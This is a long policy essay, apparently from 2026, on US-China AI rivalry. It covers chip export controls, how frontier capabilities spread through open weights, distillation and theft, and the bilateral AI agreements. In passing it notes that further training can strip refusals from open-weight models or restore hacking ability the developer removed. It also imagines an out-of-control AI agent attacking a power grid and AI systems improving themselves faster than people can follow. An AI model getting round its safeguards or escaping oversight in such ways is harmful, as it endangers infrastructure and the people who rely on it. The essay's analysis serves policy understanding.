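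Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Bessent himself noted that China had ordered few H200s while trying to develop its own chips.

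The controls have probably sped up that effort, but they did not start it. China launched a $26.1 billion state chip fund in 2014, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*, eight years before the 2022 restrictions. Faster growth also doesn't mean that China is catching up, since Nvidia is growing too. For the rest of this decade, the case for the controls looks stronger if the only question is who has more compute. Over a longer period, the controls may reduce Washington's leverage, because a threat to cut off chips won't deter China from breaking an agreement once it can make enough of its own.

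The Cairo Review essay also argues that American policy has blocked progress towards an international safety regime and will continue to. Some evidence supports this. The day after the November rule came out, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). ABC News reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Even so, Trump and Xi met three days after the rule came out and, by Bessent's account, agreed to keep humans in military decisions, so the controls don't rule out every agreement. That pledge required little of either side, though, and China might demand chips in return for accepting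 real limits on its models.

### Washington's hold on its companies

A president can promise another government that American companies will hold back, but he may lack the power to make them do it. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government testing of new models. Officials seem to go further in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them. It also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models".

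The agency's dealings with the labs over encryption show how this works and how uncertain it is. Encryption protects online banking and private messages. VandeHei reports that, from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials privately that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could break encryption. The labs had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the labs to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that, according to the New York Times, the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with it.

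On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but they did not announce a pause. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for one, according to Maura Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

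The companies went to the government voluntarily, and the government replied with a request. Voluntary cooperation can work well when both sides share a worry, but it is a weak basis for a promise to Beijing, because a company that expects to lose billions by complying may refuse.

American law gives the president more power over AI exports than over AI development and sales at home. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports, and for later transfers abroad, without consulting the public first. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have used export law to control chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it and the November rule formally scrapped it. No federal law requires a company to get a licence before it trains or sells a model within the country. A president would probably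 need a new law from Congress to enforce an agreement that banned certain training runs. He could try emergency powers instead, but the companies could challenge him in court. Research may be especially hard to stop, since a federal court ruled in 1996 that the Constitution protects encryption source code as speech.

### Beijing's hold on its companies

China's government faces fewer legal obstacles. Since 2023 its rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any AI service that could influence opinion. Chinese law also requires companies to assist state intelligence work and accommodate Communist Party organisations inside the firm. Regulators can also act abruptly. In 2020 they halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start.

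In a more recent example, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, according to the think tank IFP. The Chinese government was prepared to make the country's AI companies wait for the chips even though they are short of compute.

State money gives Beijing more influence over the companies, but also a stake in their success. Gerard DiPippo, a RAND economist quoted by CSIS, expects China's central and local governments to keep supporting high-tech industries and rising companies such as DeepSeek even if the wider economy stays weak. Officials who have funded a company's growth may be slow to punish it for breaking a treaty.

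Writers disagree about how close China's leading AI developers are to the state. The Cairo Review essay describes them as civilian, with little or no link to the armed forces, while Contrary Research stresses the Communist Party's demand that civilian technology serve military ends. Both could be right, since a company that now does only civilian work may still have to work for the military if ordered to.

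Xi's signature would therefore bind Chinese companies more reliably than Trump's would bind American ones, if Xi wanted to enforce the deal, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether he did. American companies have more freedom to resist their government, but lawsuits, leaks and a free press make it harder for the government to hide that it has stopped enforcing a deal.

### Restraint among the companies themselves

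If governments are slow, the leading developers could agree among themselves to be careful, but American competition law makes this risky. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

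The plaintiffs have a point, since companies that agree to release fewer or weaker products may harm their customers whatever their motives. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share information about dangerous flaws. A joint pause would be much harder to defend without a law authorizing it, and even a lawful pause among those four companies would leave out every Chinese developer.

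Holding back also works only while nobody else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure of the labs' findings but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The joint statement supports her view, since two rival companies found weaknesses independently. But both had enormous computing resources, and developers with less might take longer to find the same weaknesses. A delay could still be useful if banks, governments and software makers used it to replace the vulnerable encryption.

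## How advanced capabilities spread

A company that can't afford to develop a capability itself can often get it from someone who has. It can download a model, train its own model on another model's answers, steal a model's files, rent access, or hire people who know how to build it. It can also wait until training such a model becomes cheap. Governments can block some of these methods much more easily than others.

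### Downloading a model

The easiest way to get advanced capabilities is to download an open-weight model, and a little further training is often enough to remove its refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the developer can't improve the safeguards on copies people already have.

Running the best open models still takes a lot of hardware. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A gang that has only laptops can still rent those chips.

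A government can forbid its own companies from releasing a model's weights, but it must act before the release. Because the strongest open models are Chinese, Beijing has more power than Washington over the spread of capabilities through open weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that several smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming after it trained them on about 800,000 examples, mostly outputs of its own R1 model.

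In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They said the companies had reached the models through cloud providers, resellers that disguise who the customer is, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected that these companies had broken the American developers' terms of use and made distillation the core of their strategy.

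In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own architecture. It adds that Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is good evidence against the claim that Chinese developers can only distil. But it doesn't show how much distillation contributed, since some may have got past the defences and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier.

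No government can completely prevent distillation while companies sell access to their models to the public, because requests made for distillation can look like ordinary work. Developers can make it slower and more expensive by hiding a model's reasoning and watching for suspicious accounts. They can also limit a new model to a few trusted customers, which protects it from copying as well as misuse.

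### Stealing, renting and hiring

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets the model itself, with no lag. The thief might break into the developer's network or recruit an employee. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) thought that competitors, states and major terrorist groups might all try, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Governments can do a lot to prevent theft by setting security standards and helping to catch spies, and the companies also want to prevent it. A state that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so one theft might add only one actor with the model's capabilities.

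A developer that rents out access to its model can give millions of people a new capability within a day while keeping the model's weights and control over who uses it. Governments can require the developer to check who its customers are, but criminals get around such checks with stolen or resold accounts.

Pilz and colleagues observed that by 2023 leading developers published so little that efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees switching companies. Even engineers who take no files remember which methods worked and which wasted months. A government can refuse visas or prosecute people who take trade secrets, but it would struggle to stop ordinary job changes, especially in California, where many leading American developers are based and where the law generally voids agreements not to work for a competitor.

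### Cheaper training and the leaders' advantage

Capabilities would spread even if nobody copied anything, because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need less computing. Pilz and colleagues modeled the performance a developer gets as a function of the dollars invested in training compute, and this function improves over time. They described two effects of the improvement. The access effect is that reaching a given performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which helps the leaders too.

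A capability can spread widely without the frontier becoming less concentrated. Suppose a large company, a medium-sized one and a hobbyist each keep their own annual spending constant. The large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous skill. The medium-sized company does so later and the hobbyist later still, but by then the large company has developed skills that neither of them can reach.

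In practice the leaders also raise their spending and keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap closes when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits had passed 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them. Some dangerous skills could have a similar ceiling. If a model is good enough to help someone make a pandemic virus, the leader's better model matters little unless it also helps people defend themselves.

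How quickly the access effect works depends on how fast costs fall. If the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to fall from *A* to *B* is

ln(*A*/*B*) / ln(*g*).

The cost of a given AI capability would fall from $1 billion to $1 million in 6.3 years if it fell by a factor of three each year (*g* = 3), and in 3 years if it fell by a factor of ten (*g* = 10). A small firm could then afford a capability that only a large company or a state could have paid for before.

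Older evidence suggests that *g* is nearer the lower figure. Pilz and colleagues cited research in which chips' computing per dollar doubled about every two years, and the computing needed for a standard image-recognition task halved every nine months. Together these give a *g* of about 3.6. Epoch AI's data provide a rough check for language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, took less than a sixth as many and scored higher on Epoch's capabilities index. The computing needed therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year, and the cost by a factor of about 4 if chips kept getting cheaper at the old rate.

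At *g* = 4, the cost falls from $1 billion to $1 million in five years. These estimates predate the recent surge in the use of AI agents for AI research, so *g* may well be higher now.

### How far behind the followers are

To measure the lag, researchers usually take the best open-weight model's score on some test, find when a closed model first reached that score, and count the time since. They differ mainly in the tests they use:

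- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from Artificial Analysis.
- Epoch AI used its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) relied on data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete.
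- AISI tested hacking skills, both on separate exercises and in simulated company networks. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also looked only at such skills.
- CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering.

| Source | Measure | Date (2026) | Lag in months |
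|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | December | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index | January–May | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September | 4.4 |
| AISI | Hacking skills | July | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking skills | October | 6–7 |
| CAISI | Five fields, China against the US | May | 8 |

Because the best open models are Chinese, these figures also give some indication of the gap between China and the United States. China's closed models don't seem to be far ahead of its open ones. In Epoch AI's data from May, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149, slightly below the open Kimi K2.6 at 152. American open models are further behind the frontier than Chinese ones. Raschka put the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

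The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind. CAISI estimated eight months, partly because it included tests with private questions, which developers could not tune their models to. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% on a private programming test, compared with 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimates are probably more accurate for work that a model has not been specifically trained to do.

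Epoch AI also uses a lenient test for whether an open model has caught up. When it instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

All these measures omit unreleased models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in skill. As yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it shows when a closed model passed the same level, and the best closed model may since have moved well beyond it. CAISI measured the gap in skill by scoring models like pupils taking an exam. It assumed that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)), then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times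 the odds of solving a given task.

The lag between closed models and the open models that match them shows no clear trend. Epoch AI found that the average lag was slightly longer in early 2026 than in the preceding years, when it was three months. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. By December that lag had stayed about the same, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June. Even a constant lag is bad for defenders if the frontier is advancing quickly, because the models that anyone can download become more dangerous at the same pace.

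Falling costs alone can't easily explain lags this short. At *g* = 4, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 1.7 years behind. China's leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, yet their models are less than a year behind. A tenfold difference in spending would produce an eight-month lag only if *g* were about 32. More likely, Chinese developers learn much from distillation, published research and experienced staff, and avoid paying for experiments that the leaders have already shown don't work. If so, the US government could lengthen the lag somewhat by closing those channels, even if chips and algorithms kept improving.

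### What attackers gain

Cyberattacks are the clearest evidence that the spread of AI is already doing harm. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

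Even familiar attacks become harder to stop when attackers can prepare them faster. Attackers can use a published security fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers now have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

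Developers' own precautions have done little to prevent this. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with hacking (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Maier reports that Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write attack code before releasing the weights. The model still matched a closed frontier model from June in AISI's simulated networks, and anyone with the weights could try to restore the lost ability through further training.

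The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring, but it is already old. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also did not test trained biologists, who might make better use of good advice. By May 2026, the best open model already outscored o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of mid-2025, on Epoch AI's index, so the trial is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the models available now.

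### The case for openness and the case against it

Open-weight models give people AI that no large company would profit from building for them. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who use a phone with no signal to diagnose diseased cassava plants. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model, and no supplier can withdraw it. Researchers can study the parameters directly, which some safety research requires.

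Open models also put downward pressure on prices. AISI compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both solved every time, and calculated that each task cost $12.50 with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek at the developers' advertised prices. Defenders benefit too, because a hospital or a small software company can use an open model to search its own systems for flaws without asking a foreign supplier for access.

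Open weights also give some protection against a single company or government controlling access to AI, because neither can take back a model that people already have. An opinion piece in UN Today objected that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April, a private company decided by itself which forty or so organisations could use it. The piece added that some policymakers resist any regulation because government control could turn into a state monopoly. The main argument against open weights is that nobody can recall a model if it turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, and the people it harms never had a say in its release.

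The case for open release depends on the capability. Release is easier to justify for skills that help defenders about as much as attackers, provided that defenders have had time to use them first. It is much harder to justify for skills that could help someone start a pandemic, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than copying a file. Pilz and colleagues warned that even a model that is excellent at designing proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model had helped to make.

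American policy has so far favoured openness, partly because of competition with China. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

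That plan could make American companies less dependent on China, but it would do nothing to keep dangerous capabilities scarce, and more American releases might spread them faster. Banning only American releases would achieve little while the best open models come from Moonshot and Z.ai. Beijing could order those two companies to stop, but developers in France and the United Arab Emirates have also released open-weight models. Those models have been much weaker so far, but their developers would gain customers if the Chinese companies withdrew.

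## Agreements between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have been talking about AI since 2024. They have made several promises to each other, but none limits what a company may build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, at a summit in California, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the stalemate partly to the make-up of the delegations and recommends that future ones pair senior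 officials with technical experts.

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and, according to both governments, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the two countries had jointly said anything specific about military AI. The United States did not have to change its policy, which was already to keep a human in charge of nuclear launches.

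The two countries' nuclear commands would have to carry out this commitment, and neither can check whether the other complies, because a command system run by people looks the same from outside as one that a computer could trigger. The commitment also covers the decision to launch but not the software used to alert a president to incoming missiles. A leader with a few minutes to respond to a false alarm could start a nuclear war without breaking the commitment.

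### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start government talks on AI, the first such talks under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A commentary on the summit from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals and expected later meetings to manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts.

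When Xi visited Washington on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep it under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Despite this difference, they agreed to establish a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and China's list of results, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), give almost the same terms.

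Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's official account, posted by its embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), refers to human control in broader terms and does not mention military decisions.

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
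|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Incidents (September) | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Bessent: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |

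SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese list still used "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so if an ordinary model damaged a power grid, a Chinese official could ask whether the channel covers it. Trump seems to use the term for all AI, and by that definition the channel would cover an ordinary model.

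The difference in November is more serious because China would have less to explain if it later broke a promise that its published account leaves out. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it fits his own statements about human control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the pledge in writing.

### What each promise requires

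The dialogue only requires the two governments to meet and talk. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side can easily tell whether the other attends, but not whether it shares its best methods. Both have reasons to withhold some tests, because a good test for dangerous biological knowledge reveals some of that knowledge.

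The incident channel could be more useful, because it deals with a misunderstanding that neither side wants. Suppose that an AI agent running in an American data centre attacks a Chinese power company. Washington reports that the agent was out of control and that nobody ordered the attack. Let *q* be the probability that Beijing gave to a deliberate attack before it got the message, and *s* the chance that a deliberate attacker would send the same message as a cover story. If a government always reports a real accident, Beijing should now put the probability of a deliberate attack at

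*qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*).

If *q* is 50% and *s* is 80%, Beijing's suspicion falls only to 44%. If *s* is 20%, it falls to 17%. The message therefore does little to reassure Beijing unless a liar would find it hard to send, for example because it comes with computer logs that are difficult to fake or an offer to help stop the attack.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give. A public threshold would help even when neither government uses the channel. If each had promised to report any AI attack on foreign infrastructure within a day of discovering it, a government's silence after an attack would suggest that it either didn't know or was hiding something. Without a threshold, the other side could infer almost nothing from that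 silence. Both governments also depend on companies to tell them about accidents, and a company may prefer to keep quiet.

A hotline also helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to Global Times, the two militaries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which it lists separately from the AI channel. If they sign it, the memorandum may do more than the AI channel to prevent an AI-related war, because officers would talk under it about a stray drone or ship whether or not software was to blame.

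The two countries' armed forces would have to carry out the Shenzhen pledge, and its scope is uncertain. In the interview AsiaOne reported, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then spoke of "major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person would react too slowly. The first wording would seem to forbid this. The second would allow it, and might also allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets, as long as a person had launched the operation.

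"Involved" is vague too. An officer who approves a target every few seconds on a computer's recommendation is involved, but may exercise little judgement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The two countries would need to define a major operation, say what the human must know before approving it, and keep records of who decided what.

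On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. The three promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

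### Why two rivals can make a deal

Two governments that distrust each other can still reach an agreement if both fear the same outcome. Neither Trump nor Xi wants a software error to start a war, which would hurt both countries no matter whose software failed. Each side can also retaliate if the other cheats, and this works best when they carry out their promises in small, repeated steps, such as reporting incidents. If China stopped reporting, the United States could stop too, and neither would have lost much in the meantime.

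Having only two parties speeds up negotiations. Trump and Xi took about four months to go from agreeing on talks to announcing the dialogue and the channel, and two more to reach the military pledge, while UN talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than a decade. But the two leaders moved quickly partly because they asked little of each other. Negotiations would be much slower if each side had to open its data centres or stop a training run.

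A deal would also give the two governments leverage over everyone else. Washington controls exports of the leading chips, and Beijing could restrict the strongest open-weight models. If they made access to both conditional on the same safety tests, most developers elsewhere would have to accept the tests or work with inferior technology.

The United States and China are far from using their power together, because each is trying to win other countries over. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A joint policy would require Beijing to impose conditions on its new partners, which would then have less reason to choose China over the United States.

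### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the two powers could restrain each other without a deal. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compares it to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

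The argument starts with a state that seeks dominance by trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. Its rival fears that the leading state may be able to dictate terms to everyone if it succeeds, and that the rival may suffer along with the rest of the world if the leading state loses control of what it builds. The rival would therefore rather stop the project than wait for the outcome.

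Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could deter a state from starting a project to achieve AI dominance. A rival's spies could learn how far the project had got, and insiders could quietly spoil training runs. Hackers could attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort the rival could bomb it. The three argue that states are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

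To keep the arrangement stable, they wanted governments to make clear how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also wanted data centres built far from cities, and more transparency about what the machines are doing so that states are less likely to attack harmless projects. Their strategy also included keeping dangerous AI and chips from terrorists, which sabotage between great powers would not achieve.

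Whether the threat is credible depends on what the rival expects to gain from carrying it out. Let *q* be the probability that the project ends in domination or disaster, *L* the loss to the rival if it does, and *e* the chance that sabotage prevents this. Let *w* be the chance that sabotage starts a war, and *W* the loss from that war. Ignoring other costs, the rival gains by attacking if

*eqL* > *wW*.

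Suppose war would be as bad as domination, sabotage works half the time and the chance of war is 10%. The rival should then act once it thinks *q* is above 20%. If sabotage works only one time in five, it should wait until *q* is above 50%. By then the project might be finished, or the rival might be unable to tell reliably how close it was to completion.

Several critics have challenged these quantities. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could easily misjudge each other's progress. They might miss a dangerous project that needed less compute than they expected, or attack one that posed no threat. In the model's terms, he doubts that anyone can estimate *q* well.

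In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states could agree on what would trigger an attack, or that an attack would do lasting damage. If sabotage only delays a project, the rival must keep attacking. If each attack carries a 10% chance of starting a war, five attacks together carry a 41% chance.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND worried most about that war, pointing to the danger of attacking facilities in a country with nuclear weapons. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest here, because under MAIM a state may have to strike first, at a rival that has not yet harmed anyone. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, so it can leave its weapons unused as long as nobody attacks.

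Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence does not require perfect information or a precise line, since a leader may hold back if an attack is merely likely. Spies could learn much from AI companies, whose security is poor by military standards. The clearest warning sign, in their view, would be a project that hands AI research to AI systems, which could then improve themselves faster than people could follow. They also argued that the alternatives, such as an unrestrained race or trust in an unverified treaty, are worse.

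Uncertain threats can deter, but companies' growing use of AI for research makes the proposed warning sign harder to use. The leading American developers already rely heavily on AI agents, and these agents may move gradually from assisting researchers to replacing them, with no obvious day on which a rival should act.

The short lag between American and Chinese models raises another difficulty. If a Chinese developer is eight months behind and sabotage sets the American leader back a year, the Chinese developer takes the lead. The United States would then have the same reason to sabotage China. Each attack could provoke another, unless the two sides agreed to slow down together. MAIM may therefore work best as a reason to negotiate, because the fear of sabotage gives both governments an incentive to prove that they are not seeking dominance.

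### Arguments about the talks

Advocates of bilateral talks emphasise that time is limited. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that because the United States and China were the only two AI superpowers, they had a brief opportunity to set limits before the technology spread. Open-weight models have spread since then, which supports their argument but also means that part of the opportunity has already been lost.

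MacCarthy and Schonander propose a much more modest dialogue, in which the two countries would exchange technical practices without negotiating. It would cover cyberattacks, misuse of AI for weapons and failures of reliability, but not export controls, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models. Since neither side would make concessions that depend on the other keeping its word, the exchange could start despite deep distrust. It would be unlikely to prevent a race, but engineers on both sides might learn to prevent the same accidents.

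Sceptics expect China to evade any agreement that requires it to give something up. They can point to the promise Xi and President Barack Obama made in September 2015 that their governments would not knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. By 2018, a senior NSA official was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. But the promise may have reduced such hacking from China for a year or two, although security researchers had seen a decline begin before it. The promise did not hold without a reliable way to prove violations and punish them.

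Sceptics also worry that Beijing would exploit the talks even without breaking a promise. It might learn how American laboratories test their models, or refuse to continue the talks unless Washington relaxed its chip controls. Bessent, who helped negotiate the channel, shares some of this distrust. After Shenzhen he said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

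Beijing sees the same policy as containment. If the United States restricts China's access to chips and then proposes mutual limits on AI, the limits could lock in an American lead. In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Asia Times reports that in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway.

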